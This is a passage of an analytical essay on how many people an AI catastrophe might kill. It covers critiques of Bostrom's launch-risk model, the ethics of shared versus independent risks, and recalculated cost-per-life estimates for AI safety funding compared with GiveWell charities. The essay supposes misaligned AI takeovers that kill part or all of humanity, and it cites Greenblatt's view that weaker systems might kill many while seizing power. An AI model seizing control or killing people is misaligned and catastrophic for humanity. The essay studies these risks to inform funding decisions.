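A footnote then says x can also mean the expected fraction of humanity that dies at launch, rather than the chance that everyone dies. Under this definition, x is 50% whether there is a 50% chance of extinction or half of humanity is certain to die. Bostrom adds that the tolerable chance of misaligned superintelligence could plausibly be as high as 100%, since people might survive it. With Greenblatt's average of one half, for example, x would be 50% even if a takeover were certain.

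That conclusion also depends on how long the survivors live. If half of humanity dies, the other half must live more than 80 further years on average for life expectancy to rise above 40. If a misaligned AI let them live but gave them no new treatments, they would have at most 40 years, and the average across everyone would fall to at most 20. The expected fraction who die is enough for counting deaths, but not for calculating life expectancy.

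### Killing 97% of people for certain

A reader of the paper objected that, by the same formula, it would be worth killing 97% of humanity for certain so that the other 3% could live 1,400 years. The average would be 0.03 × 1,400, or 42 years, two more than people have now. In a world of eight billion, 7.76 billion people would die and 240 million would survive. The reader expected almost everyone to find this horrible, even if a lottery chose the survivors, or chose whole circles of family and friends so that fewer people lost someone close.

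The reader then argued that the original gamble is worse than the horrible deal. Both give each person a 3% chance of a very long life, but the deal is certain to leave 240 million people who could have descendants, while the gamble will probably leave nobody. Anyone who rejects the deal and cares even slightly about future generations should therefore reject the gamble too.

Bostrom replied that the model shows only that launching raises life expectancy at risks up to 97%, not that such a risk is acceptable, and that it ignores many other considerations. He also gave two reasons for treating the deals differently. Actively killing people may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the results are the same. A lottery also gives people equal chances but very unequal lives, which matters to some egalitarians.

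The first reason depends on how the reader described the deal. Suppose a launch would release a byproduct certain to kill 97% of people and spare the rest. Nobody would be setting out to kill anyone, but launching would still seem monstrous. The point about inequality is better, but it implies that x alone is not enough to decide whether a launch is acceptable, because x is 97% in both deals.

Bostrom's later models account for people valuing each extra year less when they already have many. He notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. If the simple model uses the rate of decline he takes from health economics, the limit falls only from 97% to about 93%. This adjustment can't distinguish between the two deals either, because each person has the same chance of dying in both.

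### Half of humanity, or a coin flip for everyone

The same problem is easier to see when each person has a 50% chance of dying. Every arrangement in the table has this risk, so each has four billion expected deaths.

| Arrangement | Actual deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| A lottery picks half of humanity to die | 4 billion | None |
| Each person faces a separate 50% risk | Very probably within 100,000 of 4 billion | Practically none |
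| One coin flip decides for everyone | None or 8 billion | 50% |

When billions of people face separate risks, the result is almost the same as a certain loss, because good and bad luck even out. The important difference is between these two cases and a risk that everyone shares.

In *Equity and Public Risk* (1980), Ralph Keeney showed that a preference for spreading risk fairly can favor gambling with the total number of deaths. Suppose a government can protect one of two people completely and let the other die, or divide the protection so that each faces a separate 50% risk of death. Dividing it leads to no deaths a quarter of the time, one death half of the time, and two deaths a quarter of the time. Protecting only one person also leads to one death, so the number of deaths differs between the options only when dividing the protection leads to zero or two. An official who prefers to divide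 the protection, and who judges results only by the number of deaths, must therefore prefer an even chance of zero or two deaths to one certain death. Extended to eight billion people, that preference favors an even chance that no one or everyone dies over the certain death of four billion.

Keeney also showed that this kind of fairness conflicts with *catastrophe aversion*, which Rheinberger and Treich (2016) define in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* as preferring a narrower spread of possible death tolls when the expected number of deaths is the same.

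Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich point out in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* that the conflict depends on the risks being independent. A lottery that picks exactly one of the two people to die treats them fairly, in the sense that both have the same chance, and keeps the death toll certain. Keeney and Robert Winkler distinguish in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* (1985) between fairness in the process and fairness in who actually dies. The lottery is fair only in process, while the coin flip is fair in both senses because everyone ends up with the same fate.

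People's individual risks determine the average death toll, but the actual toll can still vary widely. Blanchet, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity*, imagine a city that can afford to make two of three buildings safe from an earthquake. If it does, only the third collapses. If it spreads the money evenly, each building has a one-third chance of collapsing. The average is still one, but the actual number depends on how the collapses are linked. Exactly one building might always fall, or all three might fall a third of the time and none otherwise. Blanchet and colleagues prove that in Keeney's model, when nobody knows how the risks are linked, more equal protection always makes the total more uncertain.

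The average share of people killed in an AI takeover has the same limitation. Greenblatt estimates an average of half, with a 25% chance of extinction, but the same average is compatible with a 50% chance of extinction or no chance at all.

### The case for sharing the risk

Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, argues that when everyone will share the same fate, society is in the same position as one person taking a risk and should follow what individuals want for themselves. He calls the special dread of a shared disaster an illusion. In his view, the dread seems reasonable only because people worry that a catastrophe for one generation would endanger the next.

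For each possible outcome, his method finds the level of well-being that would be just as good if everyone had it, then averages those levels over the possibilities. Suppose we measure well-being in remaining years of life and find the equal level by averaging the square roots of people's years and squaring the result. If half of humanity has 40 years and half has none, the outcome is as good as everyone having 10 years. The coin flip gives everyone either 40 years or none, so it is worth 20 years. An ordinary average gives 20 years in both cases.

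On the same assumptions, a deal that certainly kills 97% of people is worth about 1.3 years per person, far below the 40 that people have now, while the 97% gamble is worth 42 years. So by this method, one should reject the deal that horrified the reader but accept the gamble, which is the opposite of the reader's ranking.

They disagree largely because Fleurbaey assumes a fixed population that already contains everyone who matters, including future generations. Extinction changes who will exist, so his argument cannot show that someone who cares about possible future people is under an illusion. It works much better for a presentist, who counts only people alive now.

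Even a presentist has to consider what living people want, and many of them want humanity to continue. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, criticizes Bostrom's paper for leaving this out. He expects the average person would turn down living to 1,000 if it came with even a 1% chance of dying in an AI apocalypse. Bostrom does discuss concern for other living people, but thinks it may roughly cancel out because the young care about their grandparents and their grandparents care about them. That argument doesn't cover a wish for humanity to have descendants.

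Haggstrom also thinks a solid majority of the world's population should give informed consent before anyone builds superintelligence. An average death toll is not evidence of consent. Old or sick people might accept a risk that healthy young people would refuse, and a single launch would impose that risk on both groups.

### The people left behind

Sparing survivors grief is another reason to prefer a shared risk. Rheinberger and Treich recall an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a family of four must fly and knows that one of four planes is defective, but not which one. If each takes a different plane, one of them will die and three will mourn. If they fly together, there is a 25% chance that all of them die and a 75% chance that nobody does. Each person's chance of dying is the same either way, but flying together leaves almost no chance that any of them will have to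 mourn the others.

If half of humanity were certain to die, almost every survivor would be bereaved. If the victims were chosen at random, a survivor with ten close relatives and friends would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing none of them. A coin flip between everyone dying and nobody dying would leave no survivor bereaved. Someone who cared only about their own life would therefore prefer the coin flip, since they would be just as likely to survive and would have a better life if they did.

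Survivors would also face practical hardship after losing half of the world's doctors, farmers and engineers. If this hardship killed 5% of the survivors, the toll would rise by 200 million and the two options would no longer have equal expected deaths. A mortality share that covers only the disaster would leave out these deaths.

Survivors can also carry on what the dead leave behind. Rheinberger and Treich contrast Schelling's family with the US President and Vice President, who travel separately so that one crash cannot kill both. Their families might grieve either way, but the country needs somebody to take over. Humanity can grieve as a family does, but it also needs successors, as a government does. The need for successors matters more to anyone who wants human history to continue, and is a strong reason to prefer losing half of humanity to risking everyone.

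Surveys don't help much in choosing between these arguments. Rheinberger and Treich found more evidence against catastrophe aversion than for it. In one study, 67% of respondents thought that 25 to 30 deaths in separate London Underground accidents were worse than the same number in a single accident, and 20% thought the reverse. But the surveys mostly asked about fewer than 1,000 deaths, too few to threaten society's survival.

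The answers also differ between studies. Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott reported in *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* (1982) that most people preferred one certain death to a gamble in which everyone in a group faced a separate small risk. According to Rheinberger and Treich, 100 of the 118 respondents in that study approved of sacrificing one person to spare 99 others, but in a later study 42 of 53 chose the gamble.

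### Counting lives and judging gambles

An average can still help to rule out a gamble. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent considers an upper limit of 1 in 50 million on the chance that a particle collider would destroy the Earth. With six billion people alive, that limit implies up to 120 expected deaths. Kent argues that politicians would never authorize an experiment certain to kill 120 people, so they should not accept a risk of that size either. This assumes that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the same expected number of deaths occurring for certain, which Fleurbaey would dispute. Even if that is true, a lower average would not be enough to make the experiment acceptable.

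Averages are much safer for comparing donations that reduce risk than for deciding whether to launch superintelligence. If a charity saves one life for every $4,500, a gift of $4.5 million would save about 1,000 people. An AI safety program with the same budget might have a 1 in 8 million chance of preventing eight billion deaths, which also averages 1,000 lives saved. The program would almost certainly save nobody, but a donor who wants to save as many lives as possible in expectation can treat the two gifts as equal. If the program only lowers the risk, it exposes nobody to a new danger and the likely loss is the donor's money, whereas launching superintelligence could kill people who never agreed to the risk.

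Programs that change the kind of catastrophe are harder to judge from expected deaths alone. Suppose a program replaces a 1% chance of extinction with a 2% chance of losing half of humanity. Expected deaths stay at 80 million. Someone who cares about future generations could still think the program was worth billions of dollars, while someone concerned only with people now alive might oppose it because the survivors would be bereaved.

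## Cost per life saved, recalculated across a mixture of outcomes

The estimate that AI safety work saves a life for $375 treats Ord's 10% chance of existential catastrophe as a 10% chance that eight billion people die. Most plausible corrections to that death toll raise the cost to between about $700 and $4,400 per life. At $700, AI safety is still several times as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities, such as those that distribute mosquito nets, and at $4,400 it is about as cost-effective. But estimates of how much risk the money removes vary by a factor of a hundred or more, which affects the cost per life far more than correcting the death toll does.

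### Correcting the $375

The figure of $375 per life saved comes from dividing $3 billion by 8 million expected deaths prevented (8 billion × 10% × 1%). The same money prevents fewer deaths if the average catastrophe leaves survivors, or if only people alive today count.

**Cost per life = $375 ÷ (average mortality share × cohort survival)**

| Assumption about the 10% | Average mortality share | Cohort survival | Cost per life |
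|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | 1 | 100% | $375 |
| Half of humanity dies on average | 0.5 | 100% | $750 |
| Most people die in 20 cases out of 46 | 0.39 | 100% | $960 |
| Everyone dies in one case out of ten, and nobody in the others | 0.1 | 100% | $3,750 |
| The same, counting only people alive today | 0.1 | 85% | $4,400 |

These inputs are illustrative. The one-half figure is Greenblatt's average for AI takeovers, but Ord's 10% covers more than takeovers. The 20/46 ratio comes from Christiano's 2023 estimates of a 20% chance that most people die and a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future. If "most" means 90%, the expected share of people killed is 20 ÷ 46 × 0.9, or 0.39. If it means barely over half, the share falls to 0.22 and the cost is about $1,700 per life saved. The calculation also assumes that nobody dies in the other 26 of the 46 cases, and including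 deaths there would lower the cost.

The one-in-ten figure is a single informal guess. If it is right, $3,750 is close to the maximum cost per life saved, because that estimate leaves out all deaths in the other nine in ten cases.

A cohort survival of 85% corresponds to a catastrophe in about 2043. With the average survival of 70% implied by the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, the last figure in the table would be about $5,400.

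### What a life costs at GiveWell now

GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* lists average costs for grants made from 2022 to 2024. Saving a life cost about $3,500 with vitamin A supplements, $4,000 with malaria medicine, $4,500 with cash incentives for vaccination and $5,500 with mosquito nets. Costs vary more between individual grants. GiveWell's March 2024 grants for malaria medicine had estimated costs of $3,500 per life saved in Borno, Nigeria, and $6,500 in Togo, where treating each child cost twice as much.

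More recent totals are consistent with these averages. GiveWell (2026) directed $427 million in its 2025 financial year and expects its grants to save 86,000 lives, which comes to just under $5,000 per life. The average for life-saving grants alone must be somewhat lower, because the $427 million includes grants with other main aims and the 86,000 excludes any lives those grants save.

These corrections can take AI safety from saving about twelve times as many lives per dollar as a typical top charity to saving roughly the same number. People alive today who died in a 2043 catastrophe would lose an average of about 37 years of life, while a small child saved from malaria might gain 60. At the same cost per life saved, the AI program would therefore cost about 60% more per year of life.

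The next donation to global health will probably save fewer lives per dollar than these averages suggest. In 2025 GiveWell generally considered only grants at least 8 times as cost-effective as its benchmark, while its average grant was 16 times as cost-effective. A grant that just qualified did about half as much good per dollar as the average one. If the same ratio holds for the top charities and for lives saved, saving one more life costs $7,000 to $11,000.

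That cost may rise as GiveWell receives more funding. In *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, Reid (2026) announces that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has committed a total of $4.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026 through 2028. Reid acknowledges that more funding makes each further grant less cost-effective, though he expects GiveWell to keep finding far more good opportunities than it can fund.

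### Five outcomes instead of one

A full mixture gives each outcome its own probability and mortality share. In the table below, the first three rows divide up Ord's 10%, using Greenblatt's estimates that a quarter of takeovers kill everyone and that 35% of people die in the rest. The pandemic and war rows add disasters from which humanity recovers, which Ord's 10% excludes. Both rows count only the increase in probability due to AI. The war row extends the invented 1% per decade over seven decades.

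The table counts either everyone alive at the time of a catastrophe or only those among them who are alive today. Using the expert panel's dates, the first group averages 9.6 billion people and the second 5.8 billion.

| Outcome by 2100 | Probability | Mortality share | Expected deaths, counting 9.6 billion people | Expected deaths, counting 5.8 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 2% | 1 | 192 million | 116 million |
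| Takeover with survivors | 6% | 0.35 | 202 million | 122 million |
| Disempowerment without killing | 2% | 0.01 | 2 million | 1 million |
| Pandemic attack | 1% | 0.2 | 19 million | 12 million |
| Great-power war | 7% | 0.018 | 12 million | 7 million |
| Total | | | 427 million | 258 million |

Extinction and takeover with survivors each cause a little under half of the deaths. War is the most likely outcome on the list but causes only 3% of the deaths, because most wars stay conventional. The pandemic row covers only attacks that kill a large share of humanity. Smaller epidemics of the kind Righetti modeled would add about 50,000 deaths a year on average, or roughly 4 million by 2100, which is 1% of the total.

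Someone who thinks catastrophes are usually survivable, or usually not, would fill in the table differently. In the next table, the first three rows still total 10%, and the calculations use 9.6 billion people.

| Outcome by 2100 | Low-death inputs (probability × share) | Expected deaths | High-death inputs (probability × share) | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 1% × 1 | 96 million | 8% × 1 | 768 million |
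| Takeover with survivors | 3% × 0.1 | 29 million | 1% × 0.5 | 48 million |
| Disempowerment without killing | 6% × 0 | 0 | 1% × 0.02 | 2 million |
| Pandemic attack | 0.3% × 0.1 | 3 million | 3% × 0.3 | 86 million |
| Great-power war | 2% × 0.01 | 2 million | 10% × 0.04 | 38 million |
| Total | | 130 million | | 943 million |

The low-death inputs are based on the guess that one in ten existential catastrophes causes extinction. The high-death inputs are closer to Levin's view of takeovers. They also include the full 3% chance that biorisk experts gave to a catastrophic engineered pandemic, as if AI would be responsible for all of it, which probably overstates AI's share.

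Now suppose that $3 billion lowers every probability by 1% of itself.

| Inputs | Cost per life, counting everyone alive at the time | Cost per life, counting people alive today |
|---|---|---|
| Low-death | $2,310 | $3,830 |
| Middle | $700 | $1,160 |
| High-death | $320 | $530 |

The high-death inputs give a cost of less than $375 per life saved when everyone counts, because the population will be larger than eight billion and because the money also prevents wars and pandemics. The figure at the other extreme, $3,830, is within the range for GiveWell's top charities. Counting only people alive today raises every figure by about two thirds, but would raise them by no more than about 5% if the danger came within the next three years.

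### Which input moves the result most

The middle estimate is $700 per life saved, using the middle inputs and counting everyone alive at the time. The following table shows how the result changes when one assumption is varied at a time.

| Input | Values tried | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| How much $3 billion lowers each risk | 0.1% to 10% of itself | $7,030 to $70 |
| Total probability of the first three outcomes | 1% to 20% | $4,230 to $360 |
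| Share who die in takeovers with survivors | 0.1 to 0.9 | $1,060 to $400 |
| Share of takeovers that cause extinction | 5% to 78% | $920 to $430 |
| People counted | Alive today, or everyone | $1,160 to $700 |
| Pandemic row | Low-death to high-death inputs | $730 to $610 |
| Share who die in disempowerment | 0 to 0.25 | $710 to $630 |
| War row | Low-death to high-death inputs | $720 to $660 |

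The cost per life saved depends most on the effect of the money, which changes it by a factor of 100, and next on the probability of catastrophe, which changes it by a factor of 12. Changing both takeover shares together moves the cost from about $2,070 to $380, a factor of 5.4. The choice of whom to count has a smaller effect than any of these.

The pandemic and war rows barely change the total, so their exact values matter little when estimating the value of AI safety work as a whole. They are still important to someone deciding whether to fund work on pandemics or war.

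### Which outcome a project changes

Real projects lower some risks by a larger proportion than others. Each example below costs $3 billion and uses the middle inputs. The table shows that the fall in existential risk is a poor guide to the number of deaths prevented. It can't show which project a donor should prefer, because the effect sizes are invented.

| Project | Fall in existential risk | Expected deaths prevented | Cost per life |
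|---|---|---|---|
| Prevents 1% of takeovers | 0.08 points | 3.9 million | $760 |
| Shelters 10,000 people, who then survive 1% of events that would have caused extinction | Up to 0.02 points | 2 | $1.5 billion |
| Lowers the share who die in takeovers with survivors from 35% to 34% | None | 5.8 million | $520 |
| Prevents 1% of disempowerment without killing | 0.02 points | 19,000 | $156,000 |
| Prevents 1% of the wars that AI adds | Almost none | 121,000 | $25,000 |

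The refuge might be an excellent purchase for someone who wants humanity to continue, but it would save few people alive today. This is a problem for cost-per-life estimates that combine refuges with prevention. One proposal would have funders pay $100 million to $1 billion for each 0.01-percentage-point reduction in existential risk, which works out to $125 to $1,250 per life if all eight billion people are at stake. The proposer accepted that the lives-saved figure needs a moderate penalty, because some of the most promising projects help civilization recover instead of keeping most people alive. A critic objected, more fundamentally, that the price funders are willing to pay is not evidence that anybody can deliver the reduction at that price.

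Other measures could make a takeover less deadly without making it less likely. Greenblatt notes in Redwood Research's estimates that measures that don't prevent an eventual AI takeover could still reduce deaths from earlier failed attempts. If good air filters and fast vaccines made an engineered pandemic useless as a weapon, an AI might still take over some other way, but it would have one less reason to kill billions of people. An estimate based only on the probability of takeover would leave out this benefit.

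Defenses like these would also save lives in ordinary epidemics. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated, for example, that Covid-19 vaccines prevented almost 20 million deaths in their first year. Such benefits make pandemic work look better to someone who counts present lives, and research on controlling superintelligence has no equally clear side benefit.

An estimate limited to extinction would include almost none of the benefit of preventing war. The table's $25,000 per life is also too high for a project that makes great-power war from any cause less likely. In the invented war example, AI accounts for one war in six, so a project that prevented 1% of all wars would save six times as many lives, at about $4,100 each. Most of the deaths prevented would be unrelated to AI, but a donor has no reason to ignore them.

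Projects that prevent AI takeovers can differ in how many deaths they prevent. Greenblatt expects weaker AI systems to kill a larger share of people while taking power. Research that stops early attempts by weaker systems may therefore save more people alive today per takeover prevented than research aimed at much stronger systems, if those early attempts would have succeeded or killed many people in failing.

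### How much risk the money removes

The assumption that $3 billion removes 1% of the risk comes from one estimate by 80,000 Hours. Several people who read the $375 calculation, including grantmakers, thought the assumption was too optimistic about the projects donors can fund. Such judgments can change the result greatly. For pandemics, the same comparison started from a published estimate that $250 billion would cut the risk by 1%, which gives about $104,000 per life, but it used $1,000 per life because the source called its estimate conservative.

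*Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry*, by Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), gives a wider range for AI safety of $16 to $12,000 per present life saved. The paper is mainly about preparing for a collapse of the electricity grid and uses AI safety as a comparison. It gives the range in a single sentence, citing the researchers' own unpublished results. It compares the range with GiveWell's figures at the time, $900 to $7,000, and concludes that AI safety generally saves lives more cheaply.

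The underlying model comes from earlier work by the Oxford Prioritisation Project and two researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Its inputs appear in a companion paper, *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022). Using average values, the calculation runs as follows:

1. About 500 people will be working on AI safety when dangerous systems arrive. Doubling their work would avert 3% of the bad scenarios, so each added researcher averts 0.006%.
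2. The first researchers added do about 1.4 times as much good as the average of the 500, because returns diminish.
3. Each researcher who joins now leads to 2.3 in the eventual community, counting the first. Together, they avert about 0.019% of the bad scenarios.
4. The risk of an AI catastrophe is around 5%, so one new researcher lowers it by about 1 in 100,000.
5. A researcher costs $6 million over a career.

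If a catastrophe kills eight billion people, the new researcher prevents about 83,000 expected deaths, at roughly $70 each. Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge that this is optimistic in one respect, because somebody would also have to pay the other researchers who join.

Doubling a community of 500 at $6 million each costs $3 billion, the same as in the $375 calculation. The 3% is an average over a range from 0.1% to 10%, whose midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 1%. So the two estimates largely agree about what $3 billion typically buys, and the model's range shows how uncertain that is.

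The $16 to $12,000 range almost certainly assumes that everyone dies. The 2021 paper reports that each dollar of AI safety work preserves between 8 quadrillionths and 5 trillionths of humanity's long-term potential. Treating those fractions as reductions in the chance that eight billion people die gives $25 to $15,600 per life, close to the published range. But the companion paper defines an AI catastrophe as causing either extinction or an irrecoverable loss of potential, and the second might not kill everyone, which is also a problem for the $375 estimate. If catastrophes killed half of humanity on average, the range would be $32 to $24,000 per life. If they killed a tenth, it would be $160 to $120,000.

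The middle of the original range, on a logarithmic scale, is about $440. A lower number is more appropriate for maximizing expected lives saved, because most of those lives come from the cases where research works very well. If the range covers the middle 90% of a lognormal distribution, the cost per expected life saved is about $60. That result depends on the most optimistic part of the distribution, where there is least evidence. Choosing the option with the highest rough estimate also tends to select options whose estimates are too high, which is called the *optimizer's curse*. GiveWell's analyses took years of work, while the person who proposed paying $100 million to $1 billion for each 0.01-point reduction in risk said that much of the proposal came from an afternoon of fairly clear thinking.

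Another dispute is about how fast returns diminish. One critic of the $375 estimate argued that donors will spend tens or perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars on existential risk over the next few decades, and that further donations will achieve perhaps 10 to 100 times less per dollar than the first billion. The estimate's author replied that AI safety is so immature that there may be no easy successes to use up, and that it is unclear whether past work, apart from recruiting and training people, has helped at all.

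The critic's best guess was that returns are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of total spending removes the same amount of risk. Denkenberger and colleagues assume the same in their model. The value of the next dollar is then inversely proportional to the amount already spent. If spending rises from $1 billion to $10 billion, the next dollar is a tenth as valuable, and at $100 billion it is a hundredth as valuable, which is consistent with the critic's factor of 10 to 100. Denkenberger and colleagues made their estimate for a world that had already spent $3 billion, and their conclusion might not hold at $30 billion.

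### When the death toll changes a decision

Greenblatt thinks disagreements about how many people a takeover would kill should rarely change what anyone does. He is clearly right about a donor comparing two ways of preventing the same takeovers, because the mortality share changes the cost per life saved by the same factor for both. The mortality share seldom matters to a government either. Jones notes that US agencies value an American life at around $10 million or more, which is over 2,000 times what GiveWell's charities spend to save one. Few AI programs would cost less than $10 million per life saved with a mortality share of 90% but more than that with 25%.

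The comparison with global health is closer. An AI program prevents more deaths per dollar than a charity if

**average mortality share > cost per life if everyone dies ÷ the charity's cost per life**

For the $375 estimate and a charity that saves a life for $4,500, the break-even share is 8%. If the AI program would cost $2,000 per life saved assuming the catastrophe kills everyone, the break-even share is 44%, only just below Greenblatt's average of one half. A donor who counts only people alive today must also divide the break-even share by cohort survival. If cohort survival is 85%, the 44% becomes 52%, and the charity costs less per life saved.

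Raising the mortality share from 25% to 90% changes which option is better only if the AI program would cost between $1,125 and $4,050 per life saved, assuming the catastrophe would kill everyone. If we treat the $16 to $12,000 range as lognormal, the chance that the true cost is between $1,125 and $4,050 is a little under one in five. Greenblatt's view therefore holds most of the time even in this comparison, but the exceptions are common enough that a donor still needs to do the calculation.

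Wider disagreement about how many people would die changes the result more. On the same reading, the chance that AI safety costs more per life saved than a charity that saves a life for $4,500 is about 12% if everyone dies, 21% if half of humanity dies on average, and about 50% if a tenth does.

The mortality share also affects how much money AI safety should receive before global health becomes the better use of the next dollar. Suppose returns are logarithmic and that, once the world has spent $3 billion, the next dollar prevents deaths at $375 each if the catastrophe would kill everyone. The cost per death prevented then rises to $4,500, where global health becomes the better use, when total spending reaches $36 billion. With an average mortality share of one half, it reaches $4,500 at $18 billion of spending, and with one tenth, at $3.6 billion. Two donors could therefore agree that the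 first few billion dollars are well spent but disagree about the next thirty billion only because they expect different numbers of survivors.
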